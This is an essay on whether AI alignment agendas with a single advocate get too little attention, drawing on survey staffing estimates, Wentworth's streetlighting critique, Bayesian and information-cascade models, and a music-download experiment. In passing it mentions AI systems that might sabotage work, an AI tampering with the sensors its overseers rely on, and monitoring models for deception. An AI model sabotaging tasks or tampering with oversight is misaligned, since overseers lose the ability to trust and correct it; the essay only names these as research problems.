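# Are AI alignment ideas with a single advocate explored less than they deserve?

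## What is disputed and what the terms mean

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Infra-Bayesianism, one attempt to lay foundations for solving it, is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn in a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and a few collaborators develop the theory in their own notation, and much of the work appears in long forum posts. Hardly anyone else works on it.

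Some researchers think that unfamiliar notation, an informal venue and a close association with one person keep others from examining alignment ideas with a single advocate, so that good ideas are neglected. Others think that alignment researchers are eager for good ideas, so an idea that nobody else takes up is probably weak.

### Agendas, advocates and forums

Alignment researchers usually divide their field into agendas, which are research programmes with their own aims and methods but loose boundaries. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third edition of an annual survey, covers about 70 agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, it groups work by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The compilers regard the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, which tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute, as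 very coherent. "Iterative alignment", roughly the practice of improving each model with whatever training methods are at hand, is at the other extreme. It has no leader, and most of its contributors don't see themselves as sharing an agenda.

A one-advocate idea is an idea or agenda on which work would largely stop if one person and their close collaborators stopped. This can be true even when ten people work on the idea, if they are all on one founder's payroll. It is not true of an idea pursued by two researchers who would each carry on without the other. One-advocate ideas lack uptake, which means work by people who neither originated the idea nor work for its originator.

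Much of this research first appears on two linked websites. LessWrong is a public forum where anyone can register and post, and readers can comment and vote posts up or down. A post's vote total is its "karma". The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for alignment research. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Most machine-learning researchers instead put their papers on arXiv, a repository whose moderators check that a submission looks like a scholarly paper on a suitable subject but do not referee it. Peer review is a further step, in which a journal or conference assigns a few qualified people to read the paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it.

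A forum-only writeup is research that its author publishes on one of the two forums and never turns into a paper. For a neglected idea, the important difference is that peer review obliges somebody to read a paper, whereas nobody has to read a forum post. But a forum reader who gets stuck on a definition can ask the author the same afternoon, which most journals don't offer.

### Undersampled relative to merit

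The merit of an idea is the expected value of further work on it, given all the available evidence. An idea is undersampled when it has so few full-time researchers that moving one to it from another idea would raise the expected total value of the field's work.

The number of people working on an idea doesn't show whether it is undersampled. Suppose three people work on A and three hundred on B. If the next researcher would add one unit of expected value on A and two on B, it is right to send that researcher to B, even though A has far fewer people. If the same researcher would add three units on A and two on B, A is undersampled.

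Three people may be the right number for an idea. It may have a poor chance of working, its next step may need a skill that few people have, or progress may depend on one theorem that a fourth person would not help prove any faster. A crowded idea can also be undersampled if it is good enough. The survey's staffing estimates, which the next section covers, are therefore a starting point and can't settle whether an idea is undersampled.

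The definition of merit also includes some ideas that are probably wrong. Further work is valuable partly because it shows whether an idea is any good. This work, called exploration, can be worthwhile even when an idea is unlikely to work, if success would be very valuable and a few months would be enough to find out. So a critic who shows that an idea will probably fail has not yet shown that enough people are working on it.

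### Three supposed barriers

The first barrier is private notation. Readers have to learn the symbols and definitions before they can judge whether learning them was worthwhile. Standard mathematics is useful elsewhere because thousands of other papers use it, but one person's notation is useful only if that person's idea turns out to be good. Readers who get lost also can't easily tell whether the problem is their own understanding, the writing or the theory, and most will quietly stop. A new concept sometimes needs new symbols, but they make the work harder to approach. Distillation (rewriting someone's research to make it easier to understand) is an attempt to reduce that difficulty.

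Ideas written up only on a forum are harder for academics to find, because forum posts have a weak presence in citations, conference programmes and scholarly search engines. A PhD student also gets little credit for building on a forum post. How much this matters inside the alignment field is less clear. For the 2025 survey, the compilers went through all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts filed under "AI". From arXiv they took only papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, plus everything by about 120 safety researchers. An outsider's arXiv paper that used different vocabulary was therefore easier to miss than a forum post.

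But collecting work is very different from reading it. The compilers used a language model to filter the links before going through them by hand, kept about 700 of more than 2,000, and spent roughly two hours on each entry. They concede in *Methodology* that they try to include early and hard-to-read work but mostly fail, and end up with problems that someone could already write a paper on. So for readers within the field, where an idea is published seems to be a smaller obstacle than how well it is written up.

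The third barrier arises when people know an idea by its author's name. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, the previous edition of the survey, had an entry called "Altair agent foundations". Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what goals, agents and optimisation are. Alex Altair, who ran the agenda, replied with corrections. He was calling the work "Dovetail research", a name he had not yet published anywhere, and he suggested that listing it would help people who searched for it later. The compilers had estimated the staff at 1 to 10 full-time equivalents, and he put the average for 2024 at 2. He also struck out a problem that they had thought the agenda might help with, and disputed their label for the kind of scenario it was meant to handle. These errors are small, but together they suggest how little outsiders can know about a two-person agenda, even when they are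 compiling a survey that describes it.

Naming an idea after a person can put readers off. The name doesn't describe the content, so a stranger working on the same problem won't recognise the work as relevant. Newcomers may take it for a private project they would need an invitation to join. It also tempts people to judge the idea by their opinion of the person.

A well-known advocate can also bring an idea more attention than it merits, because followers read and upvote whatever the advocate publishes and funders return their calls. The 2025 survey describes its agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type" than the previous year's. That remark is about the survey's own categories, but it suggests that some programmes had previously been included because of who led them.

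### Wentworth's postmortem and the replies to it

The best-known argument that the field neglects the wrong things is John Wentworth's post *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which he framed as a postmortem. Wentworth says most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of the problems that stand between humanity and survival. He calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there than in the park where he dropped them. Wentworth is the main advocate of his own agenda, on natural abstractions, so he has a stake in the answer.

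His main explanation is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where humans can't check the answer. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can pick out the truth. Alice comes to understand why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results to show, so he continues and his funders keep funding him, although nobody can easily measure whether his work matters. When this happens across a field, most people end up on tractable problems, whether or not those are the valuable ones.

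Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, using a third newcomer, Carol, as his example. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, sees no way to start on that problem, and turns back to something easier within seconds. She justifies the switch afterwards, perhaps by saying that the simpler version is useful marginal progress or that near-term AIs will do the hard part. Wentworth also blames recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, which he thinks brings in people without the technical background to find a way to start on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc and have them form a mostly separate community.

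Alice, Bob and Carol are illustrations, and Wentworth doesn't count how many real people followed their paths. He says he takes the streetlighting claim as given and refers doubters to other posts that argue for it. If his model is right, the size of an idea's following depends on how quickly the idea yields visible results, and so is little evidence of its merit. He grants that the easy things could turn out to be the right ones.

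The model applies only to one-advocate ideas that are hard and slow to produce results, as much of the theoretical work is. It does not support the claim that merely obscure ideas are explored too little. Alice had no trouble with notation or venue, and she left after carefully reading and understanding the problem.

Critics dispute nearly every step of Wentworth's argument. LessWrong members look back at old posts in an annual review, and one reviewer there gave his post −4, arguing that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. The reviewer read most of the post as a complaint that the average researcher's taste differs from Wentworth's. The reviewer also cites the researcher Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is predictably poor and a few people do good work anyway, so expecting alignment to be different is a high standard. Another reviewer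 gave the post +4 and found its account of flinching insightful, but doubted that researchers must aim straight at the big problem, since well-developed curiosity can also produce great work. This is a rather good defence of the lone theorist, whether or not other researchers have flinched.

One commenter on the post pointed out that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong, and guessed that sticking too long with doomed approaches has harmed the field about as much as streetlighting has. Another, writing from the perspective of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, disputed Wentworth's account of recruitment, saying that only about 20% of MATS scholars over roughly four rounds were undergraduates and that student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants. Nobody gave figures on any other part of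 Wentworth's account, and on recruitment he seems to have been wrong, at least about MATS.

A third commenter asked why, if so much research is doomed, Wentworth couldn't convince the researchers of this. Wentworth answered that people often accept that their direction is insufficient, then fall back on the claim that it is still valuable as a step or as part of a larger solution. His critics would call that a reasonable position, and it's hard to see what observation would distinguish a researcher who is rationalising from one who is right about partial progress.

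A commenter who defended mainstream alignment work recalled that sceptics once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that would never lead to real understanding, much as Wentworth dismisses the mainstream now. The commenter added that many academics disliked the GPT-2 paper, and that a paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training data to its performance, went almost unnoticed at first. This history was offered against Wentworth, but it also shows a field overlooking good work. It doesn't show how often that happens, since nobody keeps a list of overlooked papers that deserved attention.

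The general sceptical argument is that alignment has many capable people who want it to succeed, and whoever turns a neglected idea into a result gets a share of the credit. If such people looked at an idea and passed, that is a reason to think less of it. This assumes that they did look and that they judged independently. One commenter on Wentworth's post recalled that when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered agent foundations, in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that type was doomed. If many people passed on an idea for that reason, their decisions together count as one judgement.

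### Four histories behind "no uptake"

An idea without followers may have got there in four different ways, and from a distance they look the same.

Perhaps nobody read the post because it appeared in a busy week, or under a title that meant nothing to the people who needed it. In this case the lack of uptake is no evidence about the idea's merit, and fixing the problem only requires someone to read the post.

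In other cases, people read about the idea but did not understand it. They may leave confused questions in the comments, or upvote out of respect and move on. Their confusion is evidence that the writing is unclear, and perhaps weak evidence that the idea is too, because unclear writing sometimes comes from unclear thinking. A distillation, which explains the idea more clearly, would help show whether the problem is the writing or the idea.

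An idea may also have a single advocate because other people read it, understood it and rejected it. The sceptical argument has its full force only in this case, which tends to leave little public record. The survey looked for critiques of each agenda through forum links, citation searches and manual searching, and *Methodology* reports that technical critiques are somewhat rare. Researchers who try an idea for three months and give up seldom write that down. Alice, in Wentworth's story, would leave no public record, and an outsider could easily mistake her for someone who never opened the document. Her reasons for giving up also matter, because concluding that an idea is false counts against it much more heavily than failing to get a result before a grant runs out.

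The last possibility is that other people found the same idea independently and gave it another name, which alone can hide their work. The compilers mention that they had to add "steerability" to their search because some academics use it for what the forums call alignment. Where rediscovery has happened, a count of the advocate's followers understates the work on the idea, possibly by a lot, and the idea may not be undersampled even though its first advocate still works alone. Rediscovery is also some evidence that the idea is good, since someone with no loyalty to the author thought it worth pursuing.

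Real cases mix these histories. Academics may not have read a theory, most forum readers may have only half understood it, and the few specialists who finished it may have rejected it. The evidence that would distinguish the histories is mostly private, because people who looked at a theory often did not say what they concluded. This is why funders have sometimes paid people to evaluate a theory and report back.

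## How many people work on each alignment idea

The most detailed public figures come from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the annual survey whose categories the last section described. Arb Research compiled it with money from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. For the year to 30 November 2025, it covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. It excludes policy, misuse and much else. The compilers used only public information, mainly papers and blog posts, so they would probably miss an idea that exists only in private documents or on a chat server.

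The compilers started with the previous year's list of agendas, added to it from their own knowledge and a first batch of papers, and split and merged entries as they went. They also tried grouping the papers with software, but the results were poor. Ten friends in the field reviewed the draft, and the compilers then asked fifty safety researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

Most entries include a staffing estimate in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working time. Neither the review nor *Methodology* explains how the compilers arrived at these numbers. Ten agendas have an estimate of 1 to 10 FTE, which covers anything from one person to a small institute and probably means "a few people".

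The table compares five small agendas with two large ones, and adds the estimates from *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*.

| Agenda | Aim | FTE, 2024 | FTE, 2025 | People named in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | Learn how brain circuitry produces social instincts, and adapt some of it for AI | 1 | 1–5 | **Steve Byrnes only** |
| Tiling agents | Find out how an AI that modifies itself could keep its goals | no entry | 1–10 | **Abram Demski only** |
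| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and alignment, including infra-Bayesianism | 3 | 3 | Vanessa Kosoy and two others |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how minds form concepts and whether they form the same ones | 1–10 | 1–10 | John Wentworth and four others |
| Heuristic explanations | Explain a network's behaviour formally enough to predict rare, extreme outputs | 1–10 | 1–10 | Jacob Hilton and four others |
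| Concept-based interpretability | Find concepts such as deception inside a network and monitor them | 10–100 | 50–100 | Ten people |
| Iterative alignment | Train each model towards better behaviour with the methods at hand | 1,000+ | over 500 | Training teams at most AI companies |

The five small agendas add up to somewhere between 7 and 38 FTE. Even 38 is below the lowest estimate for concept-based interpretability.

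The number of names listed for an idea is a rough guide to whether it has a single advocate. Byrnes is the only name listed for brain-like AGI safety, but the entry also includes related work by Seth Herd, by Andreas Stuhlmüller, and by Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead. Heuristic explanations has five names, but the 2024 edition listed the agenda under the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, and the work might well stop if ARC did.

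An idea with a small staff isn't always obscure. Scientist AI, a proposal to build powerful models that explain the world without acting in it, also has an estimated 1 to 10 FTE. Its entry lists six funders and two people, including Yoshua Bengio, who is among the most famous researchers in AI.

### What share of the field this is

A separate organisation-by-organisation count from 2025 found 620 FTE in technical AI safety, usually rounded to 600, compared with about 300 in 2022. The learning-theoretic agenda's three FTE would be 0.5% of the field.

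This percentage combines two sources that count different things. The review estimates more than 500 FTE for iterative alignment alone, which would leave fewer than 120 of the tally's 620 for all other agendas combined. The low ends of the review's estimates add up to more than 1,600 FTE, even though several agendas have no estimate.

Part of the gap comes from double counting, because the same researcher can appear under several agendas in the review. The review also includes the large teams that train commercial models to behave well. The tally is based on a search for safety organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visits to their websites and an estimate of how many people each one had. It gives only 15 FTE for OpenAI, 30 for Google DeepMind and 40 for Anthropic.

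The tally has problems. Apart Research, which runs research sprints, appears twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that the centre had about 18 technical FTE, while the tally gave it 10. The researcher also pointed out that many academics work on safety at institutions that don't call themselves safety organisations, and the author agreed.

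Counting by organisation is an especially bad way to find lone advocates. Byrnes has his own row, with one FTE, but Wentworth and Demski don't appear. The tally does show how small the theoretical end of the field is. Agent foundations has eight active FTE, about 1.3% of the total, after MIRI lost ten when it turned to policy work.

If the total is 1,600 instead of 600, the learning-theoretic agenda's share falls from 0.5% to just under 0.2%. Its funding is also small. The 2024 edition found $123,000 in publicly announced funding for the agenda over 2023 and 2024, and $6.4 million for Redwood Research. Redwood had an estimated nine people working on AI control, the attempt to get useful work safely out of AI systems that might be trying to sabotage it.

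### Three editions compared

The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), included an agenda if the compiler had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. Its estimate for iterative alignment, then called prosaic alignment, was roughly 1,000 FTE. The 2024 estimate was "1000+" and the 2025 estimate was over 500. The field grew by about 20% in the year between those last two estimates, so the compilers must have changed how they counted. The error in this one entry is about as large as the entire 620-person tally.

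Estimates for the small agendas hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. The learning-theoretic agenda stayed at 3 FTE, and natural abstractions and heuristic explanations stayed at 1 to 10. The increase for brain-like AGI safety from 1 to "1–5" may only reflect a vaguer estimate.

Other ideas that started with one person or group spread quickly. In 2023 control was a Redwood project with perhaps ten people. By 2025 the entry also named the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. (The compilers put its staff at 5 to 50, so the low end of the range is below the 2023 figure even though four more organisations had joined.)

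Another example is a 2024 proposal from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for keeping a model's written reasoning honest enough to monitor. An estimated one person was working on it. A year later, an estimated 10 to 100 people were working on the broader agenda of monitoring written reasoning. Kokotajlo isn't among the people named under that agenda, and others were already working on related ideas, so his proposal can't account for all of the growth.

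Researchers can test control methods and the monitoring of written reasoning on existing models within weeks, and both matter directly to companies that deploy those models. Newcomers to the learning-theoretic agenda must first learn a difficult theory. Wentworth would say the field is rewarding quick results again. A sceptic would say useful ideas attract researchers within a year or two, and the others have had enough time to do so. The staffing figures fit both explanations.

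Some changes between editions come from the new categories. The 2025 edition made its agendas "less charisma-based" by folding several entries named after a person or group into broader ones. Alex Altair's agenda became part of a general entry on agent foundations, which has no staffing figure. Simplex, a small group that applies ideas from physics to interpretability, went from its own entry with 1 to 10 FTE to a shared entry with 10 to 50, which readers could easily mistake for growth.

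The broader categories are probably fairer to an idea that resembles others, because they show that its advocate isn't the only person working on that kind of approach. They are less useful for an idea with no similar ones. For example, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), Tamsin Leake's scheme for giving an AI a fully formal goal, had 1 to 10 FTE in 2024. It has no entry in 2025, and the compilers don't list it among the inactive agendas either.

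An idea can also lose its entry because its advocates have moved on to something that grew out of it. Shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of competing influences, had about four to six people when it started in spring 2022, according to *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an earlier overview of the field. The 2024 edition listed its "descendents" and described them as mostly doing experiments on machine-learning systems. By 2025 the separate entry was gone, but Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, two of the people it had named, appear under newer training methods. Someone counting shard theorists in 2025 might conclude that the idea had been abandoned, although part of it had become ordinary experimental work.

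### Which ideas the counts miss

The compilers mostly capture work that is ready to be written up as a paper, so the least-known ideas may be missing. The 2024 edition left out exploratory research that had no manifesto. It also initially left out Byrnes, who was in the 2023 edition, and the compilers restored his entry after he mentioned it in a comment. His omission removed a whole agenda, whereas missing one interpretability researcher would not change the estimate for that field.

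Another commenter on the 2024 edition described working on foundational game theory, with the eventual aim of building a superintelligence from simple, readable code. The project had no funding and wasn't on the list. It's impossible to know how many similar projects exist. Most may be weak, but the surveys can't rule out that someone is working alone on a good idea.

Small entries are also more likely to contain mistakes that nobody notices. AE Studio, a consultancy, has an agenda called "Neglected Approaches", under which it looks for promising ideas that others have overlooked and builds prototypes. The 2025 review put the agenda at 15 FTE. Sixty people had been asked to look at the draft before publication, but the published entry still contained errors. All three outputs listed for AE Studio had made-up titles, although the links led to real work, and the only critique listed didn't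 exist. Someone from AE Studio spotted this and blamed a language model, and the compilers corrected the entry.

Records of criticism can also disappear. A reader of the 2024 edition reported that a critique of QACI was gone, apparently deleted by its author, and the compilers now report finding none. Someone relying on the review would wrongly conclude that nobody had examined and rejected QACI.

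### Staffing and merit

The counts are accurate enough to show that very few people work on some ideas. Even if the count for the learning-theoretic agenda is too low by a factor of three, fewer than ten people work on it, though the counts can't show whether more people should.

Large agendas have the same problem. Sparse coding tries to break a network's internal activity into simple features that people can interpret. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for the main method and gave it lower priority, and another critic wrote that the bubble had popped. The review's staffing estimate for sparse coding nevertheless rose from 10–50 in 2024 to 50–100 in 2025. The work may still be worthwhile, but its popularity doesn't show that it is.

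Judging whether an idea has merit takes much longer than counting the people who work on it. A commenter on the 2023 edition had written assessments of other people's alignment agendas about three times. Each took around 100 hours, which was enough to state clearly why the commenter disagreed but not to resolve the disagreement. Spending 100 hours on each of the 70 agendas, instead of the compilers' two, would take one reader about three and a half years of full-time work. The same work would take less than twelve hours per person if a field of 600 people shared it.

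## What an idea's lack of followers says about its quality

If judging an idea properly takes about 100 hours, an observer may rely on other researchers' choices instead, as the sceptical argument does. Bayes' rule makes this argument exact. Once the observer learns that nobody took up an idea, the odds that it is good equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of no uptake if the idea is good, divided by the probability of no uptake if it is bad. A ratio of 1 means the lack of uptake is no evidence about the idea's quality, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence that the idea is bad.

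This example is hypothetical. Fifty researchers are qualified to work on an idea, and each examines it with probability r. A researcher who examines it takes it up with probability 0.3 if it is good and 0.03 if it is bad. The researchers decide independently, so the chance that nobody takes up the idea is (1 − 0.3r)^50 if it is good and (1 − 0.03r)^50 if it is bad. Before looking at uptake, the observer gives the idea a 10% chance of being good, or odds of 1 to 9.

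| r | Expected number who examine it | Chance of no uptake if good | Chance of no uptake if bad | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is good, given no uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 74% | 97% | 0.76 | 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 22% | 86% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.03% | 47% | 0.0006 | under 0.01% |

The researchers are equally good judges in all three rows, which differ only in how many of them looked. As that number rises, the idea goes from looking slightly less promising than before to looking almost certainly bad. At r = 0.02, there is a 36% chance that none of the fifty opened it.

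For alignment ideas, r is probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Suppose each of the fifty researchers spends 100 hours a year, surely more than most do, examining one agenda picked at random from the 70 or so in the 2025 survey. The chance that a given researcher examines a given agenda is then 1 in 70 per year, or about 0.07 over five years. Five years without followers would therefore be real evidence against the idea, lowering the 10% to about 4%, but far from a refutation.

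The observer usually doesn't know r, and this uncertainty can make a lack of followers much weaker evidence against the idea. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 90% chance that r was 0.5 and a 10% chance that it was 0.02. The idea then has a 1.6% chance of being good, over 200 times its chance if r were known to be 0.5. This is because the lack of followers makes it much more likely that hardly anyone looked at the idea.

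The other assumption that matters is the gap between 0.3 and 0.03. People like Wentworth's Alice, who left a problem once she saw that she was making no progress, would also leave a good idea that is very hard to work on. If examiners take up such an idea only 6% of the time, against 3% for a bad one, then even r = 0.5 leaves the chance that the idea is good at about 4.9%. So for hard theoretical ideas, a sceptic has to show both that competent people examined the idea and that they would have kept working on it if it were good.

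### When not reading is evidence

In the calculation, whether researchers examine an idea doesn't depend on its quality. In practice, researchers skim the first page and then decide whether to read on. If skimming gives them some indication of quality, the fact that nobody read on is also evidence about the idea's quality.

Suppose (these numbers are also made up) that a researcher who skims the idea reads on 10% of the time if it is good and 2% of the time if it is bad. If all fifty skim it and stop, the chance that it is good falls from 10% to about 0.16%, though nobody has studied it. If good and bad ideas are equally likely to put skimmers off, the chance stays at 10%.

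How much an idea's lack of followers reveals about its quality depends on what people notice when they skim the work. A clearly stated result, or an honest account of what would prove the idea wrong, is probably a sign of quality. Private notation may be almost unrelated to quality. If Wentworth is right that researchers favour quick results over valuable problems, the features that attract followers could even be signs of a worse idea.

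The fifty skims must also be independent. All fifty readers see the same first page, and if it is off-putting enough, it will stop them all. If this happens to 80% of bad ideas and 60% of good ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.75 however many people skim, and the idea still has a 7.7% chance of being good.

The same problem arises with people who read carefully. In the first example, one examiner's known refusal multiplies the idea's odds by 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72, which lowers its probability from 10% to 7.4%. Fifty independent refusals lower it to about one in a hundred million. But if the fifty examiners are former students of one mentor who taught them that the whole approach was hopeless, an observer could have predicted their answers before any of them opened the document. The philosopher Zach Barnett argues that when an observer can predict with certainty that several thinkers will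 agree, their shared belief should count only as much as one of their beliefs would alone. On this view, the fifty refusals leave the idea at 7.4%.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a similar principle, roughly that opinions wholly dependent on another person's opinion add no weight to it, but *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that this is not true in general. One reason to doubt it is that people choose whom to copy. If ten researchers decline to pursue an idea because a colleague did, and would have ignored a careless colleague, their choice is some evidence that this colleague is careful. The colleague's refusal then counts for more, though it isn't equivalent to eleven independent refusals.

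### How sensible people come to ignore their own opinions

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that copying can arise without laziness or deference, among people who reason perfectly and care only about being right.

In their model, applied to research, several researchers decide one after another whether to work on an idea that is in fact good. Each starts out thinking the idea is as likely to be good as bad, then forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers decided but not their impressions.

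The first researcher, by bad luck, gets an unfavourable impression and passes. The second likes the idea but can tell that the first did not. The two impressions cancel out, so the second tosses a coin and ends up passing. The third also likes the idea but has seen two passes, the first certainly due to an unfavourable impression and the second probably so. Weighing these against their own impression, the third puts the chance that the idea is good at 43% and passes.

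A fourth researcher can work out that the third would have passed whether or not they liked the idea, so the third decision adds no information. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also passes, as does everyone after that. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call this an informational cascade. Two of the first three researchers liked the idea, and if all three had shared their impressions, they would have put its chances at 70%.

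When each person's private impression is right with probability p, people in a long queue settle on the correct choice with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. For p = 0.7 that is about 75%, so about a quarter of cascades are wrong. An observer who sees a thousand refusals and knows they came from such a queue should therefore lower the probability that the idea is good from 50% to about 25%. If the observer mistook the refusals for independent judgements, they would be almost certain that the idea is bad.

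The even starting odds are generous to a new idea. If a researcher started at 10%, a favourable impression would raise their estimate only to about 21%. Anyone who insisted on better than even odds would then decline whatever their own impression was, without looking at what others had done, so even the first refusal would carry no information about the idea's quality. A researcher willing to join at long odds because success matters so much is more useful to everyone else, since their choice depends on what they found.

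Cascades get worse when forming an impression takes effort, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in their review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. Suppose the first researcher has looked at an idea and passed on it. If the second looked too, an unfavourable impression would confirm the pass, and a favourable one would only bring the odds back to even, where passing is as good a choice as joining. Looking can't improve the second researcher's decision, so it isn't worth even a little effort. Nobody after that looks either, so all the refusals reflect only the first researcher's opinion.

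Private notation therefore affects the sceptical argument in two ways. It makes a theory harder to examine, which lowers r, and it makes people readier to rely on whoever has already examined it. Real researchers are more curious than the ones in the model, and some specialists know enough to overrule earlier verdicts. Still, when a theory takes weeks to learn, it seems quite likely that most people who dismiss it are repeating the verdict of one or two others.

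Cascades are also fragile. Later decisions add no information, so new evidence has to outweigh only the first few. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate what happens when a thousand people choose in turn and each person's private impression is right 75% of the time. With no public information, the sequence ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if, on average, one equally reliable assessment becomes public along the way, and to 98% with ten. A few published assessments by people who have read the theory could therefore matter more than hundreds of silent decisions.

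### Refusals that nobody sees

Forum readers see follow-up posts from people who took up an idea, but they rarely see who considered it and moved on. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011) studied this situation in *Aggregate information cascades*. People in their model know how many others have adopted something, but not how many have refused it or how early their own turn comes. If they all reason correctly, they can cascade into adopting but never into refusing. If everyone who saw no adopters refused automatically, no one would ever adopt, whether the thing was good or bad. Seeing no adopters would then be uninformative, and each person would do better to trust their own impression.

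In a later version of the model, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, calculated how much the silence is worth. Impressions are again right 70% of the time and the starting odds are even. Someone who has a favourable impression and sees no adopters should put the odds that the project is good at 1.48 to 1 in a group of three, 1.03 to 1 in a group of ten and 1.001 to 1 in a group of nineteen. So even in a large group, finding no adopters cancels one favourable impression and does nothing more. (In their laboratory, people often read more into the silence than this, though in the larger groups the mistake cost them very little.)

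This differs from the example of the fifty researchers, whose silence could be almost conclusive because the observer arrives after all fifty have had their chance. Someone who doesn't know their place in the queue may well be near the front, where there are no adopters because hardly anyone has had a turn. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the 2021 review that once people have some idea of how late they come, cascades of refusal become possible again. Silence should therefore count against a theory that has been prominent for six years a good deal more than against one posted last month, where it should barely count at all.

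In the United States, a kidney from a dead donor is offered to patients on a waiting list in order, so each patient who receives the offer knows that everyone ahead has declined it. In *The Sound of Silence*, Zhang (2009) studied 275 accepted kidneys in Texas, including 58 pairs in which both kidneys came from the same donor. On average, the kidney accepted earlier in each pair went to the 30th patient in line, and the other went to the 45th. Chance would produce some gap, since Zhang sorted each pair by which kidney was accepted first. Zhang's statistical model of the patients' choices is better evidence. After allowing for tissue match, the time the kidney had spent on ice and the value of waiting for a better one, Zhang found that patients still valued a kidney less with each earlier refusal.

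Many of those patients had declined because they hoped for something better, and later patients took this as a sign that the kidney was poor. Researchers also turn down ideas they think are good, because they have a job, a grant or a better idea of their own. Zhang's simulations suggest that patients would have used kidneys much more efficiently if they had known the reasons for earlier refusals. A patient might have learned, for example, that a doctor thought the kidney was good and that an earlier patient had refused it only because of high standards. An outsider who knew why each researcher had passed on an idea would have the same advantage.

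### Finding out which kind of silence it is

The likelihood ratio depends on which of the four histories from the first section applies. If nobody read the idea, the ratio is 1, meaning the lack of followers is no evidence about its quality, unless people avoided it for reasons related to its quality.

r should count only the researchers who understood the idea well enough to judge it, and should leave out those who read it without understanding it, just as it leaves out those who never looked. Suppose 25 of the fifty open a long post, and five of them finish it and understand it. Using the figures in the table, the idea has about a 2.7% chance of being good, but an observer who counted all 25 would put the chance below 0.01%. The comments under a post give some indication of how far readers got. Questions about the definitions at the start suggest that readers stopped there, and a question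 about the final theorem means that at least one person reached the end.

Published criticism is the best evidence that people understood an idea and rejected it. A critique that identifies a false step can be much stronger evidence against the idea than many people passing over it without explanation, because others can check the critique. It also matters whether critics quote the original work or one another, since three critiques that rely on the same summary may reflect only one person's reading of the original.

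Former collaborators, mentors on training programmes and funders' grant reports are the most likely sources of information about unpublished failed attempts. An observer learns a lot about an idea from finding four attempts by people who worked separately and stopped for the same technical reason, but little from finding none.

Finding that someone else has rediscovered an idea can reverse an estimate of its quality. A search for the advocate's name or terms will miss a rediscovery, so it is better to search for the central mathematical object or the main claim in plain words, and to ask a specialist in a neighbouring field whether it looks familiar. On the example's assumptions, one person who examines an idea and takes it up multiplies the odds that it is good by ten, and it takes about seven known refusals to cancel that. A few hours spent looking for the idea under another name could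 therefore change an observer's estimate more than several more years of silence.

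## Experiments on how names and early popularity change judgement

In the cascade model, one unlucky first impression can turn everyone away from a good idea. Nobody can rerun the history of an alignment agenda to see whether it would find followers again, but researchers have done this with pop songs. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Most visitors came from a website for teenagers.

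### Eight histories of the same songs

The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. In one run of the experiment the songs appeared in random order, and in another the most downloaded songs came first.

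In all eight worlds of both runs, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the independent group. A song's share also varied more from world to world than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the list put popular songs at the top. Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank.

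A forum that shows each post's karma resembles these worlds, especially if it also places posts with more karma higher on the page. If alignment ideas behaved like the songs, an excellent idea might have far fewer followers than it deserved but would rarely have none, which gives the sceptics some support.

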